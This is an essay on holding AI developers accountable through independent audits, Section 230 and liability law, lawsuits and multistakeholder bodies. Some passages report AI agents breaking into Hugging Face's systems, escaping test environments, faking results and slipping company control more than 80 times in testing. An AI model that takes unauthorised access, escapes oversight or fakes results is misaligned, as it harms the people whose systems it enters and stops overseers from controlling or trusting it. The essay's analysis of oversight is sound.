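An assessor also depends on employees willing to explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared the way the company handled the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company. Balesni believes the company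 fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not explain what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

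Without those details, outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may legitimately punish an employee who leaks secrets, even to an assessor it invited. But if Korbak's account is correct, OpenAI dismissed someone over conversations that the investigation relied on. Other employees do not know which account is true either, and cautious ones may now tell assessors less. METR's critical findings on OpenAI's monitoring appeared on 22 October, so the relationship survived, although the testing may have happened before the dismissals.

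### Designs that would help, and how to tell

The most direct remedy for auditors' dependence on fees is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they do not control could assign auditors for fixed terms, so that an auditor would not lose its contract over a harsh report. Britain's National Consumer Council recommended similar safeguards in a 2000 checklist for self-regulation, which Gellman and Dixon reproduce. The council called for funding that does not compromise a scheme's aims, penalties large enough to matter commercially, and governing bodies on which independent members hold up to 75% of the seats or more.

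Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligence when they approve a site they should have rejected. That would give an AI auditor a reason to be careful even if the company paid it, but it could also drive away non-profits that cannot afford a lawsuit. He also made a narrower proposal, to publish the complaints that certifiers receive. This would cost less and let outsiders see which complaints an auditor had ignored.

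Auditors can hold companies to their word only if they can see enough. The contract should specify from the start which models, records and employees the auditor may examine, and it should let the auditor announce that a company has withdrawn. It should also protect employees who answer the auditor's questions within written confidentiality rules. For serious incidents, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A law could make some of this compulsory. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. An alternative, used in the nuclear industry, is for operators to inspect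 one another's plants.

Six companies are too few to repeat Edelman's statistical comparison. But a second assessor could re-examine some of the same controls without seeing the first report, and a large difference between their findings would suggest that one of them was careless or compromised. Incidents can also show how well an auditor did its work. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. When the next one happens at an audited company, the last audit report should show whether the auditor examined the control that failed and what it concluded. It would also be encouraging if a company received a damaging report, published it, delayed a release because of it and kept the same auditor.

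## Did legal immunity weaken accountability, and do AI developers have it?

Section 230 shields online services from most lawsuits over their users' posts. This weakened accountability for harms from those posts, because a court, unlike an auditor, can make a company pay for the harm. The shield had much less to do with the failure of the privacy codes. AI developers probably do not have the same protection for most of what their models write and do.

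### How Section 230 works

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel. Traditionally, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for everything it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In 1991 a federal court had treated CompuServe, a rival service, as a distributor because it did not screen the forum where the disputed statements appeared. In May 1995 a New York judge treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had content guidelines, filtered out offensive words and let its board leaders delete posts.

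The ruling penalised Prodigy for regulating itself, which gave services that wanted to avoid lawsuits a reason to stop moderating altogether. Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty, and it became law in February 1996.

Under Section 230's first main clause, an online service does not count as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The second clause protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. A service can therefore leave a post up or take it down, and it doesn't have to do anything in return for the protection. The immunity has never covered federal crimes or intellectual property, and it doesn't cover content that the service itself helped to create.

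The first clause left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor once it knew about a harmful post. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the deaths and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats, and at the worst point his phone rang about every two minutes. AOL removed the first advertisement after he complained, but others appeared.

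Zeran argued that AOL became liable once he told it about the posts. In November 1997 the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled against him, reasoning that a distributor is one kind of publisher and so has the same protection. The judges worried that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about and discourage them from looking for harmful posts, since knowing about a post could make them liable. Most other courts followed *Zeran v. AOL*, so a company could knowingly leave up a user's libel and owe the victim nothing.

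### A conditional shield for copyright

Copyright owners got stronger protection a year later, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A website that hosts a pirated film is safe from damages only if it does not already know about the infringement, has named an agent to receive complaints, and has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It must also remove the film promptly when the owner sends a proper notice. The user who posted the film can object, and the site can then restore it after ten to fourteen business days unless the owner sues.

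The judges in *Zeran* were right about the risk of this approach. People do send false copyright notices to get rid of criticism, and cautious sites comply. Yet video and web-hosting companies grew very large under the copyright rule, so conditional immunity was clearly workable. It would work less well for libel, because a host can often recognise a pirated film but has no good way to check whether a restaurant has rats.

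### What immunity does to a company's incentives

Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a precaution that would prevent $5 million of expected harm to other people. If the company must compensate its victims, it will spend the $2 million, because skipping the precaution would cost it $5 million. If it is immune, it loses only the business that bad publicity drives away, say $0.2 million, so it saves $1.8 million by skipping the precaution and leaves its victims to bear the $5 million of harm.

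In general, a company that cares only about money takes a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < (share of the harm it must pay for × harm prevented) + reputation saved

With these numbers, the precaution is worthwhile for the company only if it expects to pay for more than 36% of the harm. It may expect to pay for less, because many victims never sue and some who do cannot prove what caused their injury. Removing an immunity therefore does not guarantee that a company will be careful.

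The example also assumes that the company bears the burden of the precaution. With user posts, the cheapest precaution is usually to delete the post, which mostly harms the person who wrote it and the people who would have read it. A tenant's complaint about a landlord earns a website a fraction of a cent, while a reply to the landlord's lawyer might cost thousands of dollars, so a liable site would delete the complaint whether or not it was true. In the Stratton Oakmont case, two of the firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so Prodigy would have helped protect a fraud if it had deleted every accusation against the firm.

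The best argument for Section 230 is that its immunity often ends a case before the expensive exchange of evidence begins, which matters far more to a hobby forum than to Meta. Reason, a libertarian magazine, also credits the law with enabling search engines and social media to grow. That is plausible but harder to establish. Since 2000 the European Union has protected hosts only until they learn of illegal material, and American platforms still found hundreds of millions of users there. However, those platforms had first grown in the United States, where their immunity was stronger.

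### Backpage and the 2018 amendment

The immunity could protect a site even when it was accused of helping traffickers. Three women sued Backpage, a classified advertising site, because traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors. They alleged that Backpage had designed its posting rules to make trafficking easier. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Boston held that Section 230 barred their claims even if the allegations were true, and that any remedy would have to come from Congress. In January 2017 Senate investigators reported that Backpage had been deleting words that suggested a child was for sale and then publishing the rest of the advertisement.

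For the women, this was almost entirely a failure of accountability. The harm was foreseeable and the company had been warned about it, but the women could not make the company pay.

In April 2018 Congress amended Section 230 to allow some civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Five days before President Trump signed the amendment, federal agents had seized Backpage under criminal laws that Section 230 had never blocked. Federal prosecutors used the amendment's new criminal offence only once in its first three years. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements rather than risk a lawsuit, and sex workers complained that they had lost sites they used to screen clients. Victims had needed a remedy for years, but the amendment led sites to remove a good deal of lawful speech and produced few cases against people who helped traffickers.

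### Broken promises were mostly outside the shield

Section 230 is a poor explanation for the record of the privacy codes. It protects a company from liability for information someone else provided, but the codes concerned what companies did with data they collected themselves. When internet users sued the advertising network DoubleClick over its tracking cookies, a federal judge dismissed their federal claims in 2001, largely because the websites they visited had consented to the tracking. The users lost because the privacy statutes were weak, so repealing Section 230 would not have helped them.

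Some courts have also let people sue over a promise when Section 230 blocked the rest of their case. Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to take down fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had made, which included nude photographs and her work phone number. A Yahoo executive said she would see to it personally, but the profiles stayed up for about two months. In 2009 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that Barnes could not sue Yahoo for carelessness in leaving the profiles up, but could sue over the broken promise.

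The same court reached a similar result in 2024. Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had told users it would unmask and ban anyone who sent harassing messages. Teenagers and the family of a boy who had killed himself alleged that it never did. The court blocked their claim that an anonymous app was inherently dangerous, but allowed their claim that Yolo had misled them.

These rulings help people hold a company to its word, but only if the company made them a fairly specific promise. Barnes had an assurance from a named executive. Someone injured by an AI model would have much more trouble showing that they relied on the September 2026 accord.

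### Courts begin to treat apps as products

Lawyers found another way around the immunity by suing over how a service works instead of what its users post, though this rarely succeeded at first. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that an app with no way to block an abusive user was a defective product. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the argument in 2019 because the harm came from the former boyfriend's posts.

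In 2021 the appeals court in San Francisco let the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed car crash sue Snap for negligent design. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed the app would reward them for going faster than 100 miles an hour. The filter would have encouraged speeding even if nobody had posted a picture, so the claim did not depend on anyone else's content.

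Courts still disagree about whether the shield covers recommendation algorithms, which fall somewhere between those two cases. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that it did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. That case concerned a ten-year-old who died after the app showed her a choking "challenge". In 2025 the federal appeals court in Richmond held that the shield did cover Facebook's recommendations.

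Juries have also begun to rule against platforms. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had unlawfully collected health data from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. That case concerned Meta's own conduct, not users' posts. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child through the design of their services, a day after a New Mexico jury had also found against Meta. Snap and TikTok had settled the Los Angeles case before the trial.

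The Los Angeles verdict was worth $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). That is trivial for Meta and Google, but thousands of similar claims are pending. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), so a higher court could still rule that Section 230 should have barred the case.

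Critics of the social media addiction verdicts against Meta think Section 230 should have prevented them. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses Meta of years of terrible decisions but warns readers against celebrating the verdicts. A follow-up, *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as design defects, "effectively gutting Section 230" without a repeal. It adds that experts dispute the science of social media addiction. The legal objection has some force, because an endless feed would not addict anyone without content. It has less force against features such as late-night notifications, which a company could change without removing any posts.

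If the verdicts stand, they will have taken thirty years. During that time, companies designed the services expecting that nobody could sue them over the results.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

Whether AI developers have immunity depends on who provided the information, because Section 230 does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing it. When ChatGPT invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, no other user has posted the accusation. An article in Reason therefore concludes that the chatbot is the speaker, but notes that the question "remains a hotly debated issue". Cox and Wyden oppose extending their law to chatbots, according to Brown Political Review.

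AI companies can counter that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal says this argument should fail when a plaintiff can prove that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. That seems right for invented accusations. It is harder to decide cases where a chatbot quotes a libellous web page word for word or accurately summarises one. A search engine that displayed the same sentence would have immunity, and a court might see little difference between the two.

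A recent ruling about a data broker suggests how courts may reason about immunity for AI developers. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a case against LiveRamp, which allegedly sold dossiers on people. The court denied LiveRamp immunity because it was partly responsible for creating the dossiers, even though they included material from others. A model's answer is at least as much a new document as a dossier is. The court also suggested that merely "shaping" content forfeits the immunity. Goldman objects to this, with some reason, since almost every website shapes what its users see.

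The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 protects AI chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, according to GZERO Media. But his remark has no legal force, and the court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article in a Harvard law journal, quotes Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Elena Kagan asking at the same hearing whether changing the law's reach was a job for Congress.

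Lower courts have mostly dealt with AI tools inside social media platforms. The law firm Crowell & Moring contrasts rulings from one federal court in northern California. In *Ryan v. X*, the court held that a website keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* and *Bouck v. Meta*, it left open the possibility that a platform loses immunity when its AI helps write or improve advertisements. These rulings are consistent if the test is whether the AI selected from other people's words or added new ones.

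*Bouck* is not a strong precedent. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out that the judge had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true at this early stage of the case, and that the decision binds no other court. But a plaintiff whose case survives this stage can demand the company's internal documents, which is much of what Section 230 used to prevent. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases this early.

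### What has happened when chatbots hurt people

The best-known injury case did not test Section 230. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. Wondrasek calls this the first federal ruling to treat AI output as a company's own product. That is a little too broad, because the judge treated the app as a product only for Garcia's claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

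Character.AI raised several defences, but not Section 230. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that some companies do not expect the defence to work for chatbots. The omission is decent evidence of what the company's lawyers thought, but it meant the court had no reason to rule on Section 230. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026. The settlement gave the families a remedy but left no precedent from a higher court for later plaintiffs to use.

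Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their sixteen-year-old son's suicide over months. Brown Political Review wrote that the case might produce the first significant ruling on an AI company's liability for harm to a user.

A company without immunity can still win a lawsuit. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI for libel and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show any loss. The court decided the case on its facts under ordinary libel law, whereas Section 230 would normally have ended it before the court considered them.

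### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Section 230 seems almost irrelevant to this incident because the claim is that OpenAI's own software entered computers without permission, not that OpenAI is responsible for publishing another person's words.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

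LASST relies on two California laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The first is the state's computer crime statute, which applies to someone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. The second, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

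The second law removes a defence, which is nearly the reverse of what Section 230 did. It does not settle the case, because a defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST also has to address the requirement that a defendant act "knowingly". OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. A court could accept that OpenAI is responsible for its agents and still find that it did not knowingly break in.

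California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November that may avoid this difficulty. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's safety, and of misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If people inside the company knew about the earlier incidents, it will be hard to argue that this one was unforeseeable. OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has.

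Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that the developers or users who instruct them are responsible. He also asked whether an innocent user should pay for something unforeseen, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. That question hardly arises for Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. It will matter a great deal when a customer's agent causes damage and the developer blames the customer's instructions.

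### Bills to grant or deny a shield

Congress could grant or deny AI developers this immunity. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would exclude generative AI from the law's protection. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December. In 2025 Senator Dick Durbin and Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs.

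Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, relies on an AI tool that makes a mistake. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and keep it up to date. The bill is closer to the copyright law than to Section 230, because companies would have to do something to get protection. Whether the trade is good depends on how much the documentation would reveal. If a vague description were enough, the public would give up lawsuits and get little in return.

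Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027. A federal law that overrides state AI rules could also shield developers, though less obviously. Negligence, public nuisance and California's ban on the autonomy defence all fall under state law, so a broadly worded override could remove most current claims without mentioning immunity.

### Where lawsuits will not reach

Anthropic does not seem to assume that it has legal immunity. In a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, it warned that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal, drawing on the Reuters story, adds that the liability limits in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Anthropic also told investors that it was unclear whether the law would treat AI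 systems like online platforms, or whether it would treat an agent's actions as a product or a service.

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over one that was left out, so these warnings do not show that large claims are likely. Actual payments are better evidence. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded its insurance coverage. Even full Section 230 protection would not have helped, because the law excludes intellectual property claims. Anthropic has also promised to cover some of its business partners' losses without a cap, which gives it a strong reason to prevent those losses.

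The difference from the early internet therefore matters for harms of ordinary size with an identifiable victim, such as a hacked company or a bereaved family, but much less for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer cannot pay out more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. A $100 million precaution would be well worth the money to the public, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. The people who run the company may want to prevent a disaster anyway, but the threat of a lawsuit gives them almost no additional reason to do so.

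Insurers normally narrow this gap by demanding precautions, as in Singleton's example of electrical appliances. But in the version of the prospectus published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An insurer that caps its cover at a few billion dollars has little reason to demand precautions that would only reduce harm above that cap.

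Lawsuits also require an injury. If a developer promises to test a model for dangerous abilities but skips the test, and no harm results, no one outside the company has a loss to sue over. Yet this kind of broken promise matters most for preventing a catastrophe, and someone would have to discover and penalise it before the harm occurred.

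## Can multistakeholder bodies hold companies to account?

Lawsuits cannot enforce a promise when breaking it injures nobody, so someone else has to notice and object. A multistakeholder body, in which companies make rules together with experts and civil society, is an obvious candidate. The internet has had many such bodies, and they have been very good at coordination, which means agreeing on a standard that benefits everyone. They have also tried to hold members to account, which means making them do things that cost them money, but they have succeeded mainly when they controlled something a company could not do without.

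### Standards that everyone wants

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which dates from 1986, writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data, including those for email and the encryption that protects web traffic. It has no formal members or votes. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue, and at meetings people sometimes hum to show support. A working group adopts a proposal when its chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", which means the group has dealt with the objections even if some people still hold them.

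The IETF cannot fine companies that ignore its standards, but it rarely needs to. An email provider that ignored the email standard could not exchange messages with other providers and would soon lose its customers.

Large companies cannot easily block a standard. In 2016 a trade group for big American banks asked the IETF to keep an older method of exchanging keys in TLS 1.3, the next version of its encryption standard, because banks used that method to inspect traffic on their own networks. The working group refused. Browser makers wanted the new version and adopted it without the banks' help.

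The IETF has had less success when one company pays and another benefits. In May 2000 it advised networks to block outgoing traffic with forged source addresses, which attackers use to flood websites with data. A network that does this pays for the filtering, but most of the benefit goes to other networks. Hardly anyone disputes that the advice is sound, yet many networks still let forged traffic out.

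### ICANN and the power of a contract

Unlike the IETF, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has contractual power over companies. It coordinates the domain name system, and a company must sign a contract with it to run the registry (the master list of names) for an ending such as .org.

ICANN began in California in 1998 as a non-profit, after the Clinton administration called for a private body to manage the internet's domain name system. The US Department of Commerce kept some control, because ICANN did its central technical work under a government contract that the department could have given to another organization. That arrangement ended on 1 October 2016. New bylaws let representatives of ICANN's constituencies reject its budget and remove its directors, and made the rulings of its independent review panels binding.

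A person or company harmed by an ICANN decision can request an independent review by claiming that ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. Three neutral arbitrators hear the case, and an outside organisation, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, administers it. ICANN's *WEB Independent Review Process Update* (2021) lists this review as one of three main ways to hold ICANN to account, along with a request for reconsideration and a complaint to its ombudsman.

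The dispute over the .web domain ending shows how much a complainant can win. In 2016 Nu Dot Co won the auction for .web with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, provided the money without the other bidders' knowledge. One of them, Donuts, sued and lost, and the runner-up, Afilias, took the matter to independent review, according to Domain Name Wire's *Panel faults ICANN and tells it to make a decision on .web* (2021).

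In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had violated its articles and bylaws. According to Domain Incite's account of the ruling, ICANN should at least have decided whether the Verisign deal was acceptable before it started drawing up a contract with Nu Dot Co. The panel ordered ICANN to reimburse Afilias about $929,000 in costs. But it refused to cancel the auction or give .web to Afilias, as Verisign emphasized in *Afilias’ Rule Violations Continue to Delay .WEB*. The question went back to ICANN's board, which decided against Afilias 16 months after the ruling became final.

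This is real accountability, since outsiders judged ICANN against its own written rules and ICANN had to pay. It was also slow and expensive, and Afilias proved its case without getting what it wanted. ICANN lost again over its 2019 decision to remove price caps on .org and .info names. It had received more than 3,000 public comments, nearly all of them opposed, but was not obliged to follow them. Namecheap, a company that sells domain names, challenged the decision, and a panel found that the decision violated ICANN's bylaws, according to CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023).

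### The sale of .org

Independent review holds ICANN to its own rules. ICANN's power over the companies comes from its contracts with them, and it used that power most visibly in 2020.

In November 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for more than $1 billion. Many charities use .org, and the sale would have turned the registry from a non-profit into a for-profit company. Under the registry's contract, the sale needed ICANN's consent, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold it.

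Ethos responded to the objections by promising to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and users' data. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) explains why the directors were not satisfied. The registry's board would have had to approve the council's members, so the council might not have been independent. ICANN would have had to enforce the promises, whereas the non-profit registry had relied on internal safeguards for nearly 20 years. The sale would also have left the registry with $360 million of debt that would not have benefited .org users.

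California's attorney general supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN. The office, then held by Xavier Becerra, sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020. On 15 April, two days before the board was due to vote on the deal, Becerra wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He argued that a private equity firm "is accountable only to its investors", The Register (2020) reported. ICANN abruptly dropped the vote, according to Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's Attorney General problem* (2020), which observed that Becerra, unlike the deal's other opponents, "has teeth". On 30 April the board refused consent.

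The board said the letter was one factor but did not decide the outcome by itself. That may be true, because the board's objections to the debt and the council stand up well without the letter. But the directors had considered the sale for five months, with about 30 briefings, and had not refused it before Becerra intervened. Nobody outside the board can know how the cancelled vote would have gone. ICANN's contract seems to have given it the power to block the sale, and the possibility that a public official could take ICANN to court seems to have made it more willing to do so.

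Ethos complained that ICANN's decision to block its purchase of .org set a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Investors have some reason to worry about a body that can stop a billion-dollar sale on grounds as broad as the public interest. But those broad grounds also let ICANN weigh harm to .org's users that no specific rule covered.

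### A privacy standard that websites faked

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has no contracts with websites, so it could not make them use its Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) honestly. Under this standard, published in 2002, a site could send a short string of codes with each cookie to declare what it did with the data. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertising networks, if they had no codes or if the codes declared certain unwelcome practices.

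Microsoft's browser thus imposed a penalty that the W3C could not. But it ignored codes that did not exist and did not check whether required ones were missing, so a site could get its cookies accepted by sending meaningless codes. People had anticipated such evasion by January 2002, when the computer scientist Lorrie Cranor, who helped to develop P3P, objected on a W3C mailing list to a suggestion that sites send acceptable codes plus an extra one meaning, in effect, "just kidding". Cranor (2002) called this a clear violation of the specification.

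Eight years later, *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) used software to check the codes from 33,139 websites and found invalid, missing or contradictory ones at 11,176, about a third. Internet Explorer's default setting let through the cookies of 98% of the sites with invalid codes. Amazon's entire declaration was "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's had been "HONK". Microsoft's support website recommended an invalid string as a way round a problem with its own browser, and the study found that string 2,756 times. Privacy seals did not help much, as 134 of the sites with errors had one from TRUSTe.

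Some errors were honest mistakes, such as two swapped letters. A few companies also ran hundreds of faulty sites, so the share falls to 24% if each domain counts once. But software cannot check whether a correctly written declaration is true. Leon and colleagues examined 30 sites that used a valid string recommended on a technical blog. They could find no readable privacy policy at 15 of them, and none of the policies at the other 15 properly matched the codes. The true rate of misstatement could therefore be well above a third.

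The researchers thought the FTC could have treated false codes as deception, but the agency had brought no such case by 2010. Microsoft could also have made its browser reject faulty codes, much as browser makers later disciplined the companies that issue security certificates. That would have given sites a reason to correct their errors, though some might have switched to plausible false statements that software could not catch.

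### Do Not Track and the veto

Do Not Track was technically much simpler than P3P. A browser would send a signal asking websites not to track the user. The hard part was deciding what a company that received the signal had to do. In December 2010, FTC staff suggested that such a system could come from legislation or from "robust, enforceable self-regulation" (quoted in Gellman and Dixon).

In 2011 the W3C brought browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics together in a working group on Do Not Track, a browser signal that asks websites not to track the user. The advertisers were prepared to stop targeting adverts at people who sent the signal, but wanted to keep collecting their data for purposes such as measuring how many people saw an advert. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. The argument got worse in 2012, when Microsoft announced that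 its next browser would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting did not express a user's choice.

In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' main proposal. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, resigned that month over the lack of progress, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade coalition, left in September. The group closed in January 2019 without finishing a standard, and most websites had never honoured the signal.

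The W3C aims for consensus, which in its process means substantial support and no sustained formal objection. Suppose a rule on tracking would cost an advertising network $10 million a year. If the talks fail, the network carries on as before and loses nothing, so it has every reason to object to each draft and ask for further study. It never has to win the argument. The privacy advocates, who gain nothing from failure, are under pressure to keep weakening the rule until it costs the network almost nothing. In general, a company should accept a rule only if:

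cost of the rule < cost of having no agreement

An email provider suffers without an agreement because its messages do not get through. The advertising network loses nothing unless there is outside pressure. If failed talks carried a 40% chance of a law that would cost the network $30 million a year, failure would cost it an expected $12 million a year, and it should accept the $10 million rule. But no such law was close when the talks broke down.

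Majority voting would not have solved the problem. The chairs could overrule an objection, and did in July 2013, but they could not make anyone follow a voluntary standard. The companies that would have had to carry out the rule held the veto. Banks could not stop TLS 1.3 because browser makers could adopt it without them, but advertisers could stop Do Not Track because it depended on their compliance.

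A later browser signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better in California, where the law requires many companies to honour it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations, including that it had ignored the signal.

### Assessments that few people can read

The Global Network Initiative tries to check whether its member companies keep their promise to protect users' privacy and free expression when governments demand data or censorship. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human-rights groups, investors and academics, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist.

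A company picks an assessor from the initiative's accredited list. The assessor examines the company's policies and a selection of real cases, then reports to a board whose seats are split equally between companies and the other groups. The board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow the principles and improving over time. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all passed in the first full round, published in January 2014, and so did all eleven companies in the 2018–19 round.

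A perfect pass rate may mean the companies behaved well, but a test of good faith is also hard to fail. The public sees the board's conclusions and some anonymised examples, not the full reports. Still, the arrangement gives human-rights groups a confidential look at how companies handle government demands, which they would otherwise struggle to get. Companies might refuse to discuss those cases if everything became public.

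The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2013, a few months after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. It said that secret government orders prevented the companies from telling other members what was happening, so it could no longer endorse joint statements that relied on the companies' accounts of their own security. It did not accuse the companies of lying. Civil society groups had seats on the board but still lacked access to the most important information.

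An AI body could face the same difficulty, because the American government's test for "covered frontier models" is classified. A civil society director might vote on whether a developer had kept its promises without being allowed to know how the model performed.

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, by the initiative's director (Pielemeier, 2026), compares four recent open letters on AI governance and finds that they all call for independent oversight. In one, a project that the initiative helps to lead argues that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together. That is plausible, because a company's critics will think of questions that the company would not ask itself. The project is also recommending the initiative's own approach, and the initiative's experience suggests that good questions are not enough if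 most of the answers stay confidential. In another letter, a network of independent AI evaluators asks for the conditions for credible evaluation to be codified and enforced.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Two existing AI organisations each have some features of a multistakeholder body. The Frontier Model Forum includes most of the important American developers but gives outsiders no vote. The Partnership on AI, where outsiders hold a large share of the votes, has little control over developers.

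| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2016 |
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | About 140 companies, non-profits, universities and other groups |
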